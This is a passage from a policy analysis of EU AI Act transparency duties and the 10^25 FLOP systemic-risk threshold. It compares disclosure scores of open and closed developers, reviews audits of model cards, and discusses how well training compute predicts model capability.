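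Licences are another reason to separate the two. Chae and colleagues argue that model cards inform people, acceptable-use policies set norms and licences create legal obligations, and that grouping these together as "transparency" hides the differences. They found that 61.4% of the 500 models had permissive open-source licences, which do not allow limits on use. The EU's exemption favours this kind of licence. The developer of a small open model can tell people about its risks but has little control over what they do with it, so information is the more realistic requirement below the threshold.

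A broad duty to publish would still need limits. Test results that show how to misuse a model shouldn't be public in full, and the three state laws deal with this by allowing redactions. Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments can be required only above the risk-management line, since developers below it have no duty to carry out the assessments. The developer of an open-source model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP might meet the basic duty with a page or two on compute, data, known weaknesses and any tests it had already done.

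## What open and closed developers disclose in practice

The best-known measure of how much AI companies publish, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compares open and closed developers. Other studies cover mainly open models, but far more of them.

### How the index works

A team from Stanford and other universities has scored AI companies on their disclosures since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company's score is the number it satisfies, and the mean was 40.69.

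Thirty-four of the indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Thirty cover the model itself, including its architecture, its test results and how the company released it. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Each counts for one point. Publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies do, earns as much as publishing the compute of the final training run, which only IBM and Writer do. (Writer is an American company that sells AI to businesses.)

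The team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship model as of May 2025. Seven did, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. The team considered six of the others too important to leave out, so it wrote their reports from public documents. An AI agent helped with the search. For each company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 indicators, and missed information they had found on 4 to 16.

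Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 89.4%, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. A company's score therefore partly reflects how much effort it put into responding.

On some indicators, a company can earn the point by explaining that it doesn't have the information and naming who does. For example, a developer that rents its chips may not know how much electricity they used. A high score therefore doesn't mean that every fact is public.

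### Scores with and without open weights

| Company | Model | Weights | Who wrote the report | Main customers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | IBM | Businesses | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Writer | Businesses | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | AI21 Labs | Businesses | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Index team | Both | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Google | Both | 41 |
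| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Amazon | Businesses | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | OpenAI | Both | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Index team | Both | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Meta | Consumers | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Index team | Both | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Index team | Both | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Index team | Consumers | 14 |
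| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Index team | Both | 14 |

The five open developers average 50 and the eight closed ones about 35. This gap gives only limited support to the idea that openness and transparency go together, because much of it comes from IBM. Without IBM, the open average falls to about 39. The median open developer scores 32, compared with 37 for the median closed developer. Of the 40 possible pairings of an open developer with a closed one, the open developer has the higher score in 24, not many more than the 20 expected by chance.

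Dropping only the best open developer is a bit unfair. If Writer goes too, the closed average falls to just under 30 and the gap is about nine points. Most of what remains is due to AI21. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which Wan and colleagues call arguably the most salient open developers of 2025, average 29.7. The seven closed developers other than Writer average 29.6. (The paper gives the average for the three open companies as 30 in one place and 25.3 in another. The published scores support 30.)

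### Where publishing the weights helps

The two groups have the same average but disclose different things. The table gives the pooled share of indicators that the companies in each column satisfied.

| Topic (number of indicators) | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta | Seven closed developers | IBM and AI21 | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model information (4) | 75% | 4% | 88% | 75% |
| Data acquisition (12) | 22% | 12% | 96% | 58% |
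| Data properties (5) | 20% | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| Compute (9) | 26% | 5% | 61% | 100% |
| Capabilities (4) | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Risks (5) | 13% | 26% | 80% | 40% |
| Safeguards in the model (5) | 7% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Usage data (5) | 0% | 17% | 50% | 100% |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 10% | 39% | 86% | 86% |

The largest difference is in model information, which covers the model's size and architecture, the models it derives from, and the computing needed to run it. All five open developers satisfy at least three of the four indicators, while six of the eight closed developers satisfy none. Open developers have little choice about this, since the weights reveal the model's size and nobody can run them without knowing the architecture.

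The advantage is much smaller for training data. Alibaba and DeepSeek each satisfy 2 of the 12 indicators on how they acquired their data, while Anthropic satisfies 3. Meta satisfies 4, the same as Google.

The three open companies score lower than the closed ones on risks and safeguards, and Alibaba scores zero on both. Of the 13 companies, only AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results with the model.

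The low scores on usage and monitoring are partly excusable, since a developer can't watch what people do with models they run on their own machines. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta also offer consumer apps, and could report on those.

### Other explanations for the gap

The three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers give developers a reason to disclose, because a firm that builds on a model takes on some of its risks. People who use a chatbot at home have less need for a list of data sources. The seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54, compared with 25 for the six whose reports the team wrote. That may be because the companies know things outsiders can't find, or because a company willing to write its own report is more forthcoming. On 59% of the indicators about data, compute and other inputs, only companies that wrote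 their own reports earned a point.

The table compares open and closed developers within each of these groups, with the number of companies in brackets.

| Group | Open average | Closed average |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 50 (5) | 35 (8) |
| Wrote their own report | 64 (3) | 47 (4) |
| Team wrote the report | 29 (2) | 23 (4) |
| Sell mainly to businesses | 81 (2) | 56 (2) |
| Sell to businesses and consumers | 29 (2) | 31 (5) |
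| Sell mainly to consumers | 31 (1) | 14 (1) |

The open developers are ahead in most rows, so neither explanation accounts for the whole gap. But the groups are very small, and the two open developers in the mixed group, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are almost one data point because they received the same mark on 88 of the 100 indicators.

Judging each company on a single model also distorts the comparison. Mistral became known for its open-weight models, and the team scored it on one of them, Mistral 7B, in 2024. In 2025 the team used Medium 3, which is closed, so Mistral's score of 18 counts in the closed group. Moving that score to the open group would cut the gap from 15 points to about 7, although an open Mistral model might well have scored higher.

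The index leaves out universities and non-profits because their practices differ from those of companies, so it excludes groups like EleutherAI, which publish more than almost anyone. According to *ES-Trace* (2026), such indices also generally don't establish whether a document describes the specific release under audit.

### The 2023 and 2024 editions

The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, scored ten companies on what they had already made public. The average score was 37, and Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports top scores of 47 to 54. The three companies with open flagship models (Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI) all ranked in the top four.

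In the May 2024 edition, 14 companies submitted reports and the average score rose to 58. Much of the improvement came from these reports, which disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Open developers still scored higher than closed ones, but by less than in 2023.

The drop to 41 in 2025 does not compare like with like, because only nine indicators stayed exactly the same, 55 were new, and several of the others became stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

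Seven of the nine companies scored in both years had lower scores in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. Stricter indicators may explain some of the declines, but not all. In 2024, AI21 disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens with 6 × 10^23 FLOP. In 2025, it disclosed neither figure for its newer model. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

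Meta disclosed that pre-training for Llama 4 took a total of 7.38 million hours on H100 chips. At the speed and utilisation in the Commission's own example, that comes to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold. However, the total appears to cover more than one model, so it doesn't by itself show that any of them exceeded the threshold. A breakdown by model would be far more useful for checking this.

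No 2026 edition appears to be out as of early October 2026. Wan and colleagues expected the Act's compulsory summary of training content to raise scores on training data in later editions. By March 2026 this requirement had changed little at the biggest companies. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) passed four of the five summaries it reviewed but found none from the leading developers.

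### Model cards for popular open models

Nearly every popular open-weight model has a model card. Chae and colleagues found a card for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026, an explicit licence for 425, and an acceptable use policy for only 106.

They report that 376 of the models have safety-specific information. That is probably an overestimate, because they searched for keywords, some of them very broad. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so a model card that describes reasoning capabilities would count as mentioning those risks. They counted 256 models in this category. Similarly, the word "availability" counts towards information security.

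The criticisms of what model cards leave out are more convincing than the counts. Safety sections often warn that a model may generate harmful content without saying what the developer tested, how the model failed or what kind of attack made it fail, which gives downstream firms little to work with. Cards also rarely explain how other models influenced the developer's own. A developer may train its model on text generated by another company's model, or use another model to grade its answers, and so pass on that model's biases and tendency to refuse requests. Firms that build on the new model can't tell where its behaviour came from.

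Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" to fill these gaps. The developer would list the base model and any other models that supplied data or feedback, describe each stage of safety training, and report how the model responded to harmful requests, including those disguised as role-play. The developer would also list known weaknesses and what it had not tested.

It would help a lot with the EU's rules if developers ticked a box on the model card to show whether training took less than 10^25 FLOP, between 10^25 and 10^26, or more. Outsiders could then usually tell which side of the EU's 10^25 threshold a model is on, if the developer told the truth and counted compute as the Commission does.

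The card makes safety benchmarks optional, on the grounds that people can't understand a model's safety without first knowing which other models shaped it. For a firm choosing between models, that information seems a poor substitute for benchmark results. Chae and colleagues do ask for observed behaviour under attack, which partly makes up for the missing benchmarks.

Chae and colleagues would also add a standard use policy and write it into a modified version of the Apache 2.0 licence. In the EU, a developer that wrote a broad policy into its licence could lose the open-source exemption, and would then have to do more paperwork because it had tried to prevent misuse. But the safety card is designed to match the documentation form in the Code of Practice, so the developer would already have done some of that paperwork.

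Chae and colleagues anticipate the objection that compulsory disclosure often fails, as with privacy notices that hardly anyone reads. They reply that model cards are for technically capable readers, a reasonable answer for engineers but less convincing for patients or journalists. They also acknowledge that developers will present their own models favourably. Their sample contains no closed models, so it can't show whether open developers write better or worse cards than closed ones.

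### What open developers say about training

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) looks at pre-training in more detail. It applies 24 of the 2025 index's indicators to 41 releases from 17 families of language models, and separates two kinds of openness that the index groups together. Twenty-seven releases were open-weight. The other 14, which the paper calls open source or reproducible, also came with substantial access to training code and data, or to information for reproducing the model.

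The open-weight releases averaged 5.19 out of 24 and the reproducible ones 16.07. The best open-weight release scored 10 and the worst reproducible one 14. Part of this gap is circular, as Islam and Zaman point out, because publishing code and data both puts a release in the second group and earns it points. But this doesn't affect the low score of the first group. Those releases are open in the ordinary sense of the word, and on average they satisfy about a fifth of the requirements.

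Developers' disclosure does not reliably improve from one release to the next. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases in ten model families and found that scores fell in 11 comparisons, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its first language model to 3 for V4-Flash. Alibaba's Qwen went from 5 to 3 and back to 5, and Meta's Llama went from 10 to 6 to 8. The first Llama report listed the data sources and the amount sampled from each, and no later report in the sample gives an equivalent breakdown.

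A developer's score can fall even if it has withdrawn nothing, because Islam and Zaman give no credit for an old description, even an accurate one, when a new report doesn't say whether it still applies. They used an AI model for the first round of coding, and the second human check built on the first instead of starting afresh, so some errors may have survived. They recommend that developers state in each release which earlier descriptions still hold, which would take almost no effort.

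Other audits find the same weakness in data documentation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found no information on measures against unsuitable training data for 51.3% of 39 models, and none on reducing bias for 38.5%. Only seven models have full documentation of how their developers curated the data. The audit also notes that fine-tuned models may keep the abilities of the original model but not its documentation.

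Less popular models have much less documentation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers more than 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, of which 7.1% have their training datasets listed in the page's metadata and 29.6% have a base model named. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because some developers name their data in the text of the card instead, and more than nine in ten of these models have never received a "like", so many of them may have no users to inform.

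The pattern also appears in music generation. *MusGO* (2025) assessed 16 models. Developers were fairly open about the training procedure, and fully open about it for 11 models, but they made the training data fully open for only one.

Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it has little reason to play down the field's achievements. It praises a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, so full disclosure is possible, but the best-known open developers do not do it.

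### What comes with the weights

The next table combines the index with Islam and Zaman's audit. The third column gives counts for the five open developers in the index, and the last gives counts for the 27 open-weight releases.

| Information | Can outsiders get it from the weights? | Companies that disclose it (of 5) | Releases that disclose it (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed architecture | Largely | 5 | Not assessed |
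| Results of capability tests | No, but they can run their own | 5 | Not assessed |
| Size of the training data | No | 4 | 23 |
| Results of risk tests at release | No, but they can run their own | 2 | Not assessed |
| Mix of languages in the data | No | 1 | 2 |
| Mix of subjects in the data | No | 1 | 0 |
| Code for training the model | No | 1 | 0 |
| Compute of the final training run | No | 1 | At most 1 |
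| Energy used in training | No | 1 | Not assessed |

IBM accounts for every "1" in the third column. The last column has "at most 1" for compute because only two of the 41 releases met that indicator, and one, OLMo 2, is in the reproducible group.

The open developers in these audits mostly already publish what the open-source exemption requires, since others could do little with a model without it. They rarely disclose compute, energy use or bias checks, which the exemption lets them leave undocumented. The law therefore requires little of qualifying developers beyond what they would publish anyway, apart from the copyright policy and the training-content summary.

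The obvious reason to keep training data private is fear of lawsuits. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) explains that anyone can search a published dataset for copyrighted or personal material, whereas it is harder to prove that a closed dataset contains any. Some otherwise transparent developers now publish most of their data instead of all of it. The public loses a lot when data is withheld, because outsiders with the data and code can check whether test questions leaked into training and retrain part of the model to verify the developer's account. None of the 13 companies in the index adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its tests, which makes their published benchmark scores a little harder to trust.

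Even published data and code don't prove that the developer trained the model as described. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a model released with a tool that can rerun any single training step and check whether the result exactly matches the published record. No commercial developer in the index offers a comparable check.

Outsiders can uncover a model's training compute more easily than its training data. In its response to the index, Google argued that FLOP figures, combined with parameter counts and other details, could help competitors work out its methods. That argument is weaker for open-weight models, because their parameter counts are already public and 23 of the 27 open-weight releases state the size of their training data. For a dense model trained in a single pass over its data, these two figures are enough to estimate pre-training compute with the Commission's formula. Outsiders usually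 can't estimate the compute used for fine-tuning and private synthetic data, though, so they still have to rely on the developer's account for a model just under 10^25 FLOP.

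## Whether training compute picks out the right models

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took less than a sixth as much compute to train and beats the original GPT-4 on almost every common benchmark. Yet the Act presumes systemic risk for GPT-4 but not for DeepSeek-V3. A compute threshold can miss capable models and catch outdated ones, and moving it to reduce one error increases the other.

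### How closely compute tracks capability

Language models trained with more compute predict the next token more accurately. This is the best-established link between compute and capability, and it shows clearly in data on 231 models in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the JRC's study of the threshold. Compute is less closely linked to useful abilities. Erben and colleagues find that it only weakly predicts a model's average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This is a difficulty for the Act because the Article 55 duties are aimed at particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks.

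Epoch AI has measured how loosely training compute and benchmark scores are linked. When a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, Epoch estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model | Actual training compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmark scores (FLOP) |
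|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

Qwen-2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was trained with about a fifth less compute than the EU's threshold but performed like a model trained with well over it. The models in this comparison all date from 2024, and developers have since found more ways to improve a model without much extra pre-training.

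One way to reach the same capabilities with less compute is to train more efficiently, with better data or a better architecture. Erben and colleagues think compute at the frontier is still growing faster than efficiency, but they stress that this is highly uncertain because experiments at that scale are too expensive to run. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and developers have tended to use their efficiency gains to build bigger models instead of cutting costs. The leading companies therefore stay above a fixed threshold, while the companies behind them can reach last year's capabilities with less and less compute.

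Reinforcement learning after pre-training can also make a model more capable while its training compute stays below the threshold. According to Erben and colleagues, about 20% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, came after pre-training. That puts its total at around 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the 10^25 threshold. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests on its release in January 2025, and Epoch thinks o1 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP.

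Compute spent on reinforcement learning should count towards the total, but a model like DeepSeek-V3 would need a great deal of it to cross the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP short. If DeepSeek trained on every token it generated, using a total of about 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token, it would need about 23 trillion tokens to make up the difference, which is more than the 14.8 trillion it used for pre-training.

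Training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses to answer questions. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and it often does better with more time. Epoch doesn't estimate the training compute of such models from their scores, because the scores also reflect the compute they use to answer. Whoever runs an open-weight model decides how much compute to use on each answer, so the developer can't say exactly how capable the model will be when others run it.

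Erben and colleagues describe a future in which developers keep reusing the same base models and improve them afterwards with little compute. They say this would "invalidate compute-based governance entirely", but they saw no signs of it when they wrote in 2025. They also say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier, so their view may soon be out of date. Hacker and colleagues, writing in 2026, say reinforcement learning and efficiency gains have already undermined the threshold, but they cite other work for this and don't measure it themselves.

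The best-known defence of the threshold is *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). It argues that compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. This argument doesn't require a tight link between compute and capability. (Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI are both among the experts behind the JRC study, so these sources are not independent.) Nobody has a better way to predict a model's abilities before it exists, but a measure that is off by a factor of two or more is a poor way to sort models close to the threshold.

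### Capable models below the threshold

It is debatable whether a model like R1 belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Act defines the class by the most advanced models, so a good model several months behind them arguably belongs outside it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

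On a strict reading, no open-weight model matches the most advanced models at cyberattacks. But someone planning an attack cares about what a model can do, not how it ranks. If the best closed models of spring 2026 were dangerous enough to need adversarial testing, an open-weight model with the same abilities in autumn probably is too. One reason to disagree, given by Erben and colleagues, is that society adapts. Defenders can use newer models to find and fix the weaknesses that an older one would exploit. This seems plausible for software but is less reassuring for biological weapons, where defences take much longer to build.

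The threshold can also miss distilled models. Epoch thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train because they are small, although the full-size o1 and o3 probably took more. OpenAI keeps the weights of all of these private, but another company could publish the weights of a small model distilled from a large private one and stay under the threshold, unless the Commission treated the two as one model.

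Yew and colleagues expect some companies to engage in "FLOP-gaming" by deliberately using this route and by training small models that perform as well as bigger ones. Erben and colleagues think compute is hard to game because a developer that trains with less of it gets a weaker model. That holds for a developer starting from scratch, but not for distillation, where the developer has already spent the compute on another model.

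### The protein model ESM3

Some potentially dangerous models would stay outside the rules wherever lawmakers put the threshold. One example is ESM3, a family of protein-design models from the American company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies partial information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can therefore try out thousands of variants on a computer before making any of them. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free for academic use. The 7-billion and 98-billion-parameter versions are available only through an API with safety filters.

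Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that the Act should cover ESM3 but doesn't. They split a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing, building and weaponising the agent, and learning from tests. They admit that these ratings are subjective and that they haven't tested them. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

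Their legal argument doesn't depend on how dangerous ESM3 is, because only a general-purpose model can be classed as posing systemic risk, even by designation. The Act gives some support for treating ESM3 as general-purpose, since recital 98 says that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. But the Commission's guidelines make that hard to argue. The Commission's test for a general-purpose model includes the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, because it thinks no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. The guidelines also list models of physical systems as examples of models that are out of scope.

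Qureshi and colleagues point out that Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, includes biological sequences as a type of input and output. They take this as a sign that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. They may be right, but lawmakers may instead have been thinking of a chatbot that can read DNA.

One of their figures looks wrong, and it matters for the remedy. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the training compute of the smallest ESM3 model, with 771 billion training tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so one pass through that data with 1.4 billion parameters takes only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and reaching their figure would take about 165 passes. With the 98 billion parameters of the largest version, it would take two or three. The figure therefore probably belongs to the largest version, and the smallest, which is the downloadable one, is probably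 below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission expects of a general-purpose model.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 as it stands.
- The Commission could revise its guidelines to drop or loosen the language criterion.
- Lawmakers could amend the Act so that a model can be designated without being general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

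They prefer a quick designation followed by new guidelines. If the compute figure is for the largest version, removing only the language criterion would bring in the model that EvolutionaryScale already keeps behind filters and probably leave out the one that anyone can run. Amending the Act would take much longer but would also work for small models.

### Old models above the threshold

Epoch has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it thinks are below that threshold but can't confidently rule out. Its list stops around the middle of 2025, so the current number is certainly higher. Epoch rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative.

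Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many models are over the threshold now. Erben and colleagues' projections for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models. The higher figures would be a serious problem for the AI Office, because the unit that supervises the most advanced models has 37 officials, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian news report that draws on Politico.

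Many of the models on Epoch's list are far from the frontier. GPT-4 is more than three and a half years older than Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that topped Epoch's capability index in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* features both in a test of leading models. GPT-4 was already far behind in compute by February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3. Epoch estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about 22 times as much as GPT-4. If the largest training runs have kept growing 4.6 times a year, as Epoch assumes in its median projection, the largest in October 2026 would by extrapolation be around 6 × 10^27 FLOP, or 600 times the threshold.

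Closed developers can deal with this problem by retiring old models before their duties start in August 2027. An open-weight developer can take down its download page, but other people will still have copies, and it isn't clear that its duties would end. Needless duties could therefore last longer for open-weight developers.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 captures older models that probably don't pose systemic risks. They want it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which they think regulators could examine properly. They also discuss tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. Epoch gives numerical estimates for 25 of its 33 models, which shows roughly what each option would have done in mid-2025:

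| Threshold | Models above it, of the 25 with estimates |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (current) | 25 |
| 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP (a tenth of Grok-3) | 6 |
| 10^26 FLOP (recommended) | 2 |

A threshold of 10^26 wouldn't stay selective for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models above it by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Its low and high scenarios are 10 and 80 models for 2027, and 61 and 528 for 2030. On Epoch's median projection, the recommended threshold would have covered the intended number of models for about a year. This is partly why Erben and colleagues want a review twice a year.

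Tying the threshold to the largest training run solves that problem, but Erben and colleagues see three drawbacks. Developers couldn't plan ahead, leading companies could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose, and the threshold would rise even when efficiency gains were making smaller models more capable.

Raising the threshold would also exclude Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, all of them open-weight. Dropping these ageing models would do little harm, but their successors could also be trained with up to 10^26 FLOP without a presumption of systemic risk. A developer as efficient as DeepSeek could probably train a near-frontier model with that much compute. Erben and colleagues would rather rely on designation for such cases, because lowering the threshold would also bring in many old models.

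### Where the current open-weight models stand

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from a few product lines. The table shows what is known about earlier models in five of them. The last column gives pre-training compute, calculated with the formula from commonly cited token counts and parameter counts, including only the parameters active for each token.

| Line | Developer | Epoch's figure (FLOP) | Estimate from the formula (FLOP) |
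|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | Z.ai | GLM-4: 1.2 × 10^25; GLM-4-Plus: 3.6 × 10^25 | GLM-4.5: 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | Mistral Large: 1.1 × 10^25; Mistral Large 2: 2.1 × 10^25 | – |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2: 1.0 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3: 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | – | Kimi K2: 3.0 × 10^24 |
| MiMo | Xiaomi | – | – |

Epoch's list predates the current flagship of each of these lines, and an earlier model's figure doesn't show whether the current one is over the threshold. GLM-4-Plus, from 2024, was well over it on Epoch's low-precision estimate, but GLM-4.5, from 2025, was well under it because it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token.

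A new model could just as easily go back over the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A model with 32 billion active parameters would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach it, but one with 100 billion would need only about 17 trillion, which is less than Z.ai used for GLM-4.5.

According to tportal, the unit that supervises the most advanced models will also oversee Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. This suggests that officials think these companies have, or will soon have, models that pose systemic risk, though it isn't a decision to classify any particular model.

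### A figure that few developers publish

The law presumes systemic risk from training compute, a figure the public usually can't see. Of the 33 models on Epoch's list, only Inflection-2, a 2023 model from the American start-up Inflection AI, is there because its developer announced the figure. Epoch estimated the rest from parameter counts, hardware, costs, benchmark scores or, for the most speculative estimates, the developer's resources.

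The arithmetic adds little error. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple formula, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a detailed calculation that gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, however, the hardware method and the parameter method can differ by up to a factor of two. With that much uncertainty, an outsider can't tell which side of the threshold a model is on if its true figure is between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. Nine of the 25 models with estimates are in the upper half of that range.

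Six of the models used between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. That is close enough to the threshold that their developers could have reported a figure below it in good faith, given the 30% margin of error the Commission allows.

The AI Office can demand the figures, but it also needs to check them. Erben and colleagues suggest that it could require both methods and compare the results, protect whistleblowers, keep a database of large computing clusters, and ask cloud companies about the jobs they run. They doubt that the Act gives the Office the power to get data from cloud companies, and most of these checks would need other countries to cooperate.

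They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This test would catch a developer that under-reported its compute, but it would also flag an honest developer that trained its model efficiently. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored like a model trained with more than four times its compute.

The Commission's counting rules make training compute harder to check because they exclude several techniques, such as training reward models. Measurements from a chip can't separate two processes that run on it at the same time, so an auditor might not be able to tell compute that counts from compute that doesn't. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding specific techniques partly for this reason. Yew and colleagues add that developers could spread training across many separate devices, which would make the total very difficult to measure. That might give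 a developer a reasonable excuse for not knowing that its model was over the threshold.

Heim and Koessler are right that outsiders can verify compute, if the outsider is a regulator with access to a cloud company's records. A firm deciding whether it is entitled to documentation for an open-source model doesn't have that access.

### Whether the corrections work

Supporters of the threshold don't claim that it is accurate on its own. Erben and colleagues say that classification "does not need to be perfect", because the Commission can designate models that the threshold misses. Providers can also contest a classification. Whether these corrections are enough depends on whether the Commission and providers use them, and so far there is little public evidence on whether they do.

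Providers have had little reason to contest the classification of the models on Epoch's list, because the models all date from before August 2025 and those already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Newer models would be a better test, but the Commission can accept a provider's arguments without announcing it, and by early October 2026 it had not published its list of systemic-risk models, which would show any designations.

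The AI Office first used its investigatory powers on 29 August 2026, when it sent requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Such requests could produce evidence for a later designation.

Designation also takes longer than applying the compute threshold, because the Commission has to examine a model's capabilities or impact, which it can only do properly once the model exists. A few months' delay may not matter much for a closed model, because the developer can still add safeguards. If the weights are already public, the Commission can impose duties on the developer, but it can't recall the weights.

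The JRC has studied other ways to choose models, with separate publications on identifying high-impact capabilities, on safety benchmarks, and on a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the reliance on a single number as a departure from lawmakers' original, technologically neutral approach to AI systems. Even so, Erben and colleagues conclude that the alternatives do worse than compute as a test before release.

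The scientific panel is best placed to advise on a change. According to the European Commission, its tasks include advising on how to classify general-purpose models, and its members' expertise includes measuring compute. So far it has focused on other subjects. A special meeting on 9 October 2026 dealt with incidents in which developers lost control of models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of the 23 November meeting, lists the topics for the panel's first work as evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission mentions neither an alert about a particular model nor any advice on the compute threshold, though it invited members to propose further topics.

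## Whether the systemic-risk duties can be met once weights are public

Article 55 of the AI Act puts the same four duties on every provider of a model with systemic risk. A provider that hosts its model can carry out all four for as long as it offers the model. A provider that publishes the weights can still test the model but loses most of its control over what happens afterwards.

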